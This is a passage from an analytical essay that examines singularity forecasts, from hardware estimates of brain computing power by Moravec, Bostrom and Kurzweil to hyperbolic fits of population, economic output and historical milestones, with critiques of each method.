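These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to one. For the software, Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012. He used these estimates to make a case for superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only to present the case in favour, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

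### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two dates come from different calculations, and hardware decides only the second.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by scaling up from models of particular regions, much as Moravec did. A model of how the brain locates sounds implies about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum implies about 10<sup>15</sup>. He uses 10<sup>16</sup> to leave a margin for safety. He expected supercomputers to reach this level by about 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.

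Kurzweil expected the software to come later than the hardware. He thought the models drawn from brain scans would be ready in the mid-2020s, then allowed engineers a few more years to combine them with the hardware and pass the Turing test, which gives 2029. If the hardware had arrived five years early, the date would hardly have moved, because in his timetable engineers would still have been waiting for the models.

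For 2045, he compared the computing power that people would buy in a single year with the power of every human brain:

- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second.
- The world spends about $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computing, enough for 10<sup>9</sup> purchases of $1,000.
- One year's new computers therefore perform 10<sup>35</sup> operations per second.
- Ten billion brains at 10<sup>16</sup> each perform 10<sup>26</sup>.
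- The new computers are a billion times as powerful as all the brains together.

The multiplication is correct. Ten billion is more people than were alive in 2005, but a smaller number would barely change the result. The price of computing matters much more. To go from 10<sup>16</sup> operations for $1,000 in 2020 to 10<sup>26</sup> in 2045, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. Under his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil expected doubling times to keep shrinking. If computing power instead doubled once a year from 2020, the billionfold ratio would arrive in 2053, and at eighteen months per doubling it would arrive in 2070.

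Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold; the arithmetic doesn't determine it. He calculated that by the early 2030s each year's new computers would already roughly match all human brains, but he did not consider this a deep enough change to count as the singularity. At his rate of nine months per doubling, a millionfold threshold would put the singularity in about 2037 and a trillionfold one in about 2052. All these ratios also treat operations as if they were intelligence, so a warehouse of computers doing payroll adds as much to the total as one doing physics.

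Kurzweil has kept both dates. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, repeats 2029 for human-level AI. In an interview that year, he told the New York Times that people would merge with AI by 2045, according to Slashdot's summary, *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*.

### How far the dates move

If two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, the dates they give differ by only about ten doublings of computer power. The assumed doubling time affects the forecast more, because the whole wait is proportional to it.

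The table applies the formula to a personal computer of 1997, which performed about 100 MIPS, or 10<sup>8</sup> operations per second. It gives the year in which a computer at about the same price would match each estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years | Delay if doubling takes two years instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
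| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1988) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 17 years |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 | 20 years |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 | 27 years |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom's upper estimate) | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 | 30 years |

Raising the estimate a thousandfold, from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, delays parity by ten years if computer power doubles every year and by twenty if it doubles every two years. Using both the higher estimate and the slower trend moves the date from 2017 to 2057.

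A forecaster in 1998 could defend any of the three doubling times with data, since Moravec reported all of them for different decades. Bostrom, who used the faster two, warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and most of the dates in the table are further ahead than that.

### How much of a neuron must a computer copy?

Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's upper estimate differ mainly in how much detail they let a computer leave out. Moravec's allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He agreed that this probably wasn't enough to simulate one, but he was counting what a thousand neurons achieve together.

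Anders Sandberg, whose comments appeared alongside Hanson's (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina is a good sample of the brain, because it is a flat, highly specialised sheet while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He made a rough estimate from the cortex instead, which seems to be organised in columns of about 100 neurons. If there are about 10<sup>8</sup> columns and each connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

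Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". For example, simulating every electron in a pocket calculator's circuits would need an enormous computer, but a very small program can do the same sums. His reply works for the retina, because engineers know what the retina computes, but less well for the cortex, where nobody in 1998 could say which activity could be left out.

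An older estimate suggests that simulating the retina would take far more computing power than Moravec allowed. John Stevens wrote in the magazine Byte in 1985 that fully simulating one retinal nerve cell for a hundredth of a second would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. The passage is quoted in a forum thread with the same title as Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* If the simulation took three minutes on a machine that performed 10<sup>8</sup> operations per second, simulating ten million such cells in real time would require about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, nearly twenty billion times what Moravec allowed for the whole retina.

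That is almost the same as Vinge's ten orders of magnitude, and it comes from a part of the nervous system whose function a modest program can imitate. Simulating a cell in full detail can therefore take billions of times more computing than performing the cell's function. This weakens the argument that a complicated neuron must do a correspondingly large amount of useful computation, though it doesn't prove that the same saving is available everywhere in the brain.

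Copying a particular person's brain leaves less room to simplify, because nobody can check in advance which details make that person who they are. Grace notes that Sandberg and Bostrom's report on whole brain emulation estimates that a network of individually simulated neurons would need about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. In a postscript to his paper, Bostrom scaled up the far more detailed neurons of the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a small column of cortex, and got about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> for a whole brain. That figure fits a brain of ten billion neurons, and would be ten times higher with the hundred billion in his original paper.

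### Does software follow hardware?

Moravec's supervisor at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. He believed the field lacked ideas, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, a formula based on computer power can't predict when human-level AI will arrive.

Moravec answered with the history of the computers used in AI research. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers had less and less money for equipment, so their machines stayed at about 1 MIPS, and AI made little progress. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years robots began to drive across the country and programs began to recognise speech. Chess programs had run on the largest computers since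 before 1990, and they improved throughout.

Hanson pointed out that these successes came from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Other researchers worked on problems where they thought programs were limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those. He also asked whether, if computing power really determined the pace of progress, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

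In Moravec's model, a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20. If the field fires half of them and spends the money on computers, the rest succeed in year 19. If it keeps only ten researchers and gives each a supercomputer, they could have enough power in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, because discovery takes trial and error and a good deal of luck.

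He conceded part of Hanson's point by bringing in trial and error. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each. If researchers could all work at once without getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would recommend this, because each discovery depends on earlier ones. For the same reason, parity alone can't give the date the work will be finished.

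The most defensible version of Moravec's claim is that better hardware makes the trials cheaper. Bostrom hoped better hardware would also let programmers avoid writing most of the software by hand. A network of artificial neurons could learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones and conversation, if neuroscientists supplied the learning rules and a suitable starting structure. He thought the cortex needed little inborn detail. In one experiment, surgeons redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features.

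Bostrom correctly expected machines to learn, but he was wrong about how they would do it. He wrote that backpropagation, a method that adjusts the connections in an artificial network according to its errors, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. With much faster computers and much more data, it scaled extremely well, and engineers now use it to train language models with billions of adjustable connections. The method already existed in 1998, but it looked like a dead end partly because the hardware was too weak. This supports Moravec's view over McCarthy's, though engineers also needed many smaller ideas to make very large networks work.

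The formula also leaves out learning time, because it compares a computer with an adult brain that has already learned. Thirty years of experience at 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second comes to about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Doing that much computing in three months requires a machine 120 times as fast as a brain. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own, then copy the finished program into each robot. Copying also answers his question about wasting a supercomputer on one imitation human, since one expensive training run can supply millions of machines.

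### The complexity brake

The best-known attack on Kurzweil's dates is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that running today's programs faster would not be enough. Programmers would have to write much better ones, which would first require a scientific understanding of human thought.

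Allen and Greaves did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially. As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they find more special cases and must expand their theories to cover them. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They also objected that the law of accelerating returns describes past progress and is not a physical law, so it could stop holding. They argued that a singularity by 2045 would need breakthroughs that no one can predict from a trend.

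Kurzweil answered a week later, in the same magazine, with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He agreed that his law is not a law of physics, but compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas even though the movements of its individual molecules are unpredictable. He also denied that software stands still, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster again.

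He argued mainly that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves believed, because the genome that specifies it is too small. He put the design information at about 50 million bytes after compression, and concluded that most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeating simple patterns and from learning. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, when he contrasted the brain's 100 billion neurons with a genome of only a few billion bits.

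The genome argument shows that a short description of a brain exists, but not that anyone can find or understand it quickly. To read the genome, a cell needs chemistry that the genome doesn't describe, much as a short computer program needs a complicated machine to run it. The comparison with a gas is also weaker than it sounds. Physicists can explain why many independent molecules produce a steady average, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience may depend on one laboratory, whose failure could delay everyone else. The figures for algorithms are better evidence, though they come from a problem that mathematicians had already defined exactly.

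Allen and Greaves made a good case that understanding the brain would be slow, but a weaker one that AI had to wait for it. Engineers have since trained programs that converse, write and solve problems without first working out how people do these things, so the slow pace of brain research has largely not held AI back. But Kurzweil had also expected AI to depend on that research. His date of 2029 may turn out to be about right even though models of brain regions, which were supposed to determine the date, contributed little.

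### Has hardware parity been reached?

Supercomputers passed the lower estimates long ago. Moravec noted that several machines exceeded his 1988 figure by the early 2000s, and that in 2004 engineers at Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. He had predicted that a $10 million machine would reach that figure before 2010, and this happened several years early. In October 2005 Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which exceeded Moravec's later figure and fell within the range of dates Bostrom had predicted. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in 2022.

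For cheap hardware, the answer depends on graphics cards, which perform many simple operations at once. A card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999 performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, and at least twice as many on the less precise 16-bit numbers that AI programs often use. Each $1,000 therefore buys roughly 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer.

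| Brain estimate | Operations per second | Largest supercomputer | $1,000 of hardware, at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Reached in the early 2000s | Reached |
| Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | Reached by 2005 | Roughly reached |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | Reached in 2011 | About 100 times short |
| Bostrom's upper estimate | 10<sup>17</sup> | Reached in 2018 | About 1,000 times short |
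| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | Reached in 2022 | About 10,000 times short |
| Blue Brain detail, from Bostrom | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Only with low-precision arithmetic | Far short |
| Vinge's ten orders of magnitude | about 10<sup>21</sup> | Not reached | Far short |

The last row assumes that the largest computers of 1992 performed about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. The row above it depends on what counts as an operation. Official rankings of supercomputers use precise 64-bit arithmetic, and no ranked machine had come near 10<sup>19</sup> by 2025. But a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a size that companies reached in 2024, can perform about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Moravec's instructions, Bostrom's signals and Nvidia's multiplications are also different units, so any of these comparisons could be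 wrong by a factor of about ten or more.

In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts estimated when a computer could match a brain for no more than a brain costs to run. It gave a 30 per cent chance that this had already happened, a 45 per cent chance that it would happen by 2040, and a 25 per cent chance that it would happen later. The group could not say with confidence whether that point had passed, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ so much.

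Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware has held up best. He expected home computers to reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second before 2030, and one with a good graphics card now roughly does. Between a 1997 personal computer and a 2025 graphics card, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled about every eighteen months, though the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips makes the trend look stronger than it is.

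Kurzweil's original calculation requires computing power per dollar to grow far faster than its old rate of doubling every eighteen months. At that rate, $1,000 will buy his 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second in about 2035, some fifteen years late, and the 10<sup>26</sup> behind his date of 2045 in about 2085. Higher spending could make up part of the difference, but at the old rate $1,000 will buy only about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in 2045, and the world would have to spend a hundred million times Kurzweil's trillion dollars a year to reach his billionfold figure.

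## What dates do the long curves of history give?

Some forecasters fitted a curve to centuries of population figures, economic output or famous events, and read off the date at which the curve becomes infinite. This calculation leaves out computers and needs no estimate of the brain's power, but it works only if the growth has been hyperbolic.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they put the date in the paper's title. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist, and all three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

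They began with the reason most populations level off. Crowded animals compete for food and attract predators, so each one leaves fewer descendants, and the total follows an S-curve, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, and a large coalition may cope with nature better than a small one. Growth per head would then rise with numbers instead of falling. In symbols,

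dN/dt = aN<sup>1 + 1/k</sup>

where N is the population and a and k are constants. This is the growth equation with φ above 1, so N becomes infinite at a finite date. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

The estimates typically lie within about 7 per cent of this curve. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The population on this curve therefore doubles each time the number of years left halves, which takes about 33 years from 1960 and five years from late 2016. The paper prints a slightly shorter doubling time, which doesn't follow from its exponent. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives about 30 years for 1960, which matches the printed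 version.

The fit has a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so it points to a date between 2021 and 2032. The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs the formula backwards. The formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The second result shows the risk of using a curve outside the period it fits.

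The formula also fails before it reaches infinity. If every woman of childbearing age, about a quarter of the population, had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The formula passes that rate four years before doomsday, so it had to fail by the end of 2022 even with unlimited food. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought food would not run out, because technology had always kept up, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. Their formula does not reach one person per square metre of land until about eleven hours before doomsday.

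### When the population left the curve

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says the population fell below the forecast around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the population above it in 1994. The forecast and the population were so close in those years that errors in counting the world's people could account for the difference. After that they diverged quickly. The formula reaches 8.2 billion, the actual population in 2025, in 2004.

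Growth had stopped accelerating long before 1993. Cohen puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), which wrongly calls the model exponential. In 1965 the formula required growth of only 1.6 per cent a year, while the actual rate was above 2 per cent, so the population rose above the formula's figure. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than the formula required, but it stayed above that figure for almost twenty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The title was correct, because there were about 5 billion people and the formula gives 4.7 billion, but the acceleration had been over for about twenty years. People who check only whether a quantity is above or below a forecast can miss such a change for a generation.

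The two diverged because people had fewer children. Medicine and better food had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, which produced the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Then birth rates fell too. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep families at just over two children, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, though the population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen. The birth rate fell without a worldwide control mechanism. Some governments put heavy pressure on parents, but most families became smaller as more children survived, girls stayed longer at school and contraception became available.

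Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions don't explain very clearly why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a better mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions for everyone to use. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which allowed more children to survive rather than making their parents richer. The larger population then invented things even faster.

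In this model the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, and the population rises with technology. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so dN/dt = cN<sup>2</sup>, where N is the population and c is a constant. Von Foerster and his co-authors had found almost exactly this equation by fitting the data.

Kremer showed that the world's population grew faster as it got larger, from one million BC until recent times. He also found a natural experiment in the melting of the ice about twelve thousand years ago, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans arrived. They had, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania,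 while the people of Flinders Island had died out. But with only five regions, other differences could also explain this ranking, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Kremer's model can also account for the break in the 1960s. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children as they get richer. New ideas then raise incomes instead of adding people who could produce more ideas. For hyperbolic growth to return, extra output would have to produce extra inventors by some means other than more births.

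### Later dates from population and output

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette repeated the exercise with more recent data on world population, economic output and stock-market indices. Their curves also have ripples, which become shorter as the singularity approaches. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and expected a change of regime rather than infinite quantities. Sandberg quotes their passage on this, as does Kendiukhov in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

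Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked, and they dated the peak to 1970. They treated it as the curve rounding off near its end, since the eighty years between the peak and their predicted date are only about 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. But this makes their date hard to test, because if a change of regime can begin eighty years early, almost anything that happens in the twenty-first century could count as part of it.

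In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled world output using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that change the path of later growth. It therefore gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047.

Roodman didn't believe output would become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. He took the result as a sign that steady growth is not the natural state of the world economy, which might speed up enormously or collapse. His basic model leaves out natural resources, and he noted that explosive growth can turn into collapse once a model includes the damage that growth does to them. If the historical pattern continued, he thought AI would be the most likely cause. This fits Kremer's mechanism, because if machines could do research,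 people could use extra output to build more machines that invent things.

Recent growth has not followed the curve. On a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising, but world output grew by almost 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since. Roodman's date therefore depends on the long acceleration before 1970 resuming after a half-century pause.

### Hanson's growth modes

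Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes much the same history without a curve that reaches infinity. It divides two million years of world output into three periods, each with its own steady doubling time. Growth would then have sped up suddenly between periods rather than smoothly along a single curve.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
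|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the jump is similar | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, or eight to nine doublings. From this Hanson concluded that within the next century a new mode might appear in which the world economy would double within days or weeks. He said the evidence for this was weak. There have been only two transitions, and the same method would have produced a prediction for the third from any two jumps.

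In Hanson's model the economy is still moving from farming to industry, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it is approaching. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, while doubling in 6.3 years would require growth of about 11 per cent a year. Growth has slowed since the 1960s instead of rising towards that rate, which counts against Hanson's curve as well as Roodman's.

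On a hyperbolic curve, growth speeds up visibly for decades before the singularity. In Hanson's model, growth can remain ordinary until shortly before the change, so the absence of acceleration today would be little evidence that the change is far off.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the Internet

A third group of forecasts is based on lists of great events, from the first stars to the Internet, and on how quickly one follows another. Such events are harder to count than population or output.

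Modis (2024) recalls in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* how he drew up such a list in 2002. He took events from thirteen sources, grouped those that fell close together, and ended up with 28 milestones. Kurzweil used these data for several charts in *The Singularity Is Near*. The best-known chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

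In the later part of the list, the gaps between events get steadily shorter. About 6,100 years separate the invention of agriculture from the wheel and writing. The next gaps are about 2,500 years to democracy in Greece, 1,000 to the fall of Rome and 900 to the Renaissance. The gaps after that are 310 years to the Industrial Revolution, 125 to modern physics, 50 to nuclear energy and 45 to the Internet.

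The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 turning points, which begins with the origin of life and ends with the collapse of the communist bloc. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the formulas that earlier work by Panov and the social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted to the two lists:

- For the list Kurzweil used, milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year).
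- For Panov's list, milestones per year = 1.886 ÷ (2027 − year).

The gap after each event is therefore about half the time left until 2029 or 2027. If this continued, infinitely many milestones would happen before that date, at ever shorter intervals.

These dates are very close to von Foerster's 2026, but they don't necessarily confirm it, because in his population formula the number of people becomes infinite, while in the milestone formulas events become infinitely frequent. Bellina and colleagues argue that earlier writers were wrong to treat the two as the same process.

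### Do people just remember recent events better?

The obvious objection is that recent events dominate the list because people remember them better. Far more people could name five important inventions from the twentieth century than from the ninth.

This bias can produce a singularity by itself. Imagine a historian who picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago, and so on, because she knows less detail the further back she looks. Each gap between events is half as long as the one before, so a curve fitted to her list would put the singularity in the year she wrote it. A historian in ancient Rome who chose events the same way would have got a date in ancient Rome. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

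In both real lists, the gaps are also about half the time left until a date soon after the list was written. Kurzweil tried to answer the charge of selection by plotting fifteen separate lists, which showed much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that one person's taste produced the line, but nearly all the people who made those lists lived in the late twentieth century and shared a view of the past.

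Change could still have accelerated even if the objection is right. Stone tools stayed almost the same for hundreds of thousands of years, and population estimates do not depend on which inventions historians admire. But the objection makes the dates of 2027 and 2029 nearly worthless, because memory alone could have produced dates very close to them.

### Modis's answer to Kurzweil

Modis himself doesn't think his milestones lead to a singularity. He assumes that they are all about equally important and that an event brings more complexity if the next one follows it sooner, so he measures complexity as one divided by the gap. He then fits two curves to the results. One is exponential, and the other is a logistic life cycle, a bell-shaped curve that rises to a peak and falls again. They give very different dates for the next milestones:

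| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

His curve is exponential in the number of milestones rather than in years. Each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so the curve behaves like a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time, and all the remaining milestones occur by about 2022.

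Modis argues that none of the five events in the exponential column happened, because nothing after the mid-1990s compares with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This is good evidence against the curve but weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who calculated his date of 2045 from the price of computing, not from this chart.

There is less evidence for the logistic curve. According to Modis, the two curves fit the past about equally well except at the most recent point, so the choice between a singularity and a long decline depends largely on a single gap, and also on what he counts as a milestone. If ChatGPT's release in late 2022 counted, it would be 13 years too late for the exponential curve and 11 years too early for the logistic one.

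Modis supports the decline with an argument from physics. Cream stirred into coffee forms a pattern that is simple at first, complicated halfway through and simple again at the end, and he expects the world's complexity to pass its peak in the same way. But the cup is a closed system that settles down, while the Earth keeps receiving energy from the sun. Modis accepts that the world his milestones describe is an open system, which leaves little reason to expect its complexity to peak around now.

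### What a fitted infinity can show

Bellina and colleagues fitted the population, output and milestone data again. The table compares their dates with the earlier ones.

| Data | Year of the fit | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population, AD 1 to the 1950s | 1960 | 2026 ± 5.5 |
| Population, output and share prices | 2001 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Output since 10,000 BC | 2020 | 2047 (median) |
| Milestones, Kurzweil's chart | 2020 | 2029 |
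| Milestones, Panov's list | 2020 | 2027 |
| Milestones, Kurzweil's chart | 2025 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Milestones, Panov's list | 2025 | 2016 ± 3 |
| Population since AD 1000 | 2025 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Output since AD 700 | 2025 | 2048 ± 0.4 |

The same list of milestones can give 2027 or 2016, depending on the method. Bellina and colleagues' date of 2058 also seems to contain a mistake. They count the events on that list back from 2020, but it puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure 50 years ago, which is roughly right only if the count starts in 2000. Correcting this would move their date to about 2038.

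The dates can move by much more than their margins. With the same kind of formula and sixty more years of data, the date for population moved from 2026 to 2084, a shift of more than ten times the original margin. These margins measure how precisely the data determine the curve's constants if the curve has the right shape, but they don't include the chance that the shape is wrong.

The curve clearly no longer fits population growth. The refitted formula implies an increase of about 120 million people a year, but the actual increase averaged 75 million between 2020 and 2023. The formula's figure is 60 per cent too high, though Bellina and colleagues describe the two as agreeing. According to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so the formula reaches infinity at about the time the real population is likely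 to start falling.

A good fit doesn't identify the cause of the growth either. Kremer derived the N<sup>2</sup> in his equation from people sharing ideas, while Bellina and colleagues derive it from the number of possible pairs of parents. Kremer's explanation is more convincing, because doubling the number of possible partners doesn't double the number of children each couple has. But the population figures fit both explanations equally well. The cause matters for the forecast because machines that have ideas might restart the growth if ideas drove it, but could not if couples did.

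Bellina and colleagues say that a real system has no singularity, because change comes in separate steps and only a smooth curve can reach infinity. They predict milestones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of their own date of 2058. But in their method each gap is about two-thirds of the one before, so gaps of 30 and 20 years are followed by gaps of 13, 9 and 6. All the gaps together add up to less than 90 years, however many there are, so the milestones still converge on a date shortly after 2100.

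Their objection to using the date to predict the future is stronger. When a fitted curve reaches infinity, some writers, including Korotayev, conclude that growth must soon slow down, while others conclude that a leap in technology is coming. The equations include neither resource limits nor new technologies, so they can't support one conclusion over the other. Population left its curve about sixty years before the date, in a gradual slowdown rather than a catastrophe or a leap.

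Even when new ideas come from combining old ones, their number need not reach infinity. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since the later nineteenth century, although patents combine existing technologies in much the way their model assumes. Patents vary enormously in value, so counting them is a rough measure of invention, but a more direct one than population.

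### A sum of S-curves

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe AI as a series of S-curves, which level off instead of rising to infinity, each beginning before the last has finished. They count the well-known AI systems built between 1950 and 2023 and find three waves, which grew fastest in about 1957, 1993 and 2024. They expect the present wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A separate count of AI research papers gives nearly the same dates.

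Both counts measure activity rather than ability. If a few companies built fewer but much more capable systems, the curve would flatten while AI improved faster than ever.

The fit is also less decisive than it looks. The three waves match the data far better than a single exponential does, but they have ten adjustable numbers. Jin and colleagues also tested a curve from the rippled family that Johansen and Sornette used, which has a critical date built in. Its average percentage error was worse than that of the three waves, but it did almost exactly as well on two of the other measures. The record of AI systems is therefore compatible with both a curve that levels off and one that breaks down at a finite date.

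Kurzweil could accept the three waves, since his law of accelerating returns allows for a succession of S-curves. In the fit, the first wave levels off at about 15 systems, the second adds about 63 and the third about 1,665. Overall progress accelerates as long as new waves keep coming and growing like this, but the model cannot predict whether there will be a fourth.

The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. The third wave reaches its midpoint in mid-2024, just after the data end, and Modis's logistic curve reaches its midpoint at his most recent milestone. Until growth has clearly slowed, the data contain very little information about the ceiling, so a slightly different choice of data or method can move the midpoint by years. Jin and colleagues plan to refit their model every year, which should show whether 2024 was the peak or whether the midpoint moves later as they add data.

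## How wide was the range of dates, and why do so many fall between 2030 and 2050?

Published dates for the singularity run from 2000 to about 2400, although people often say that the literature put it between 2030 and 2050. Several well-known scientists and engineers thought it would never happen. The dates also refer to different events, which is easy to forget when people repeat only the years.

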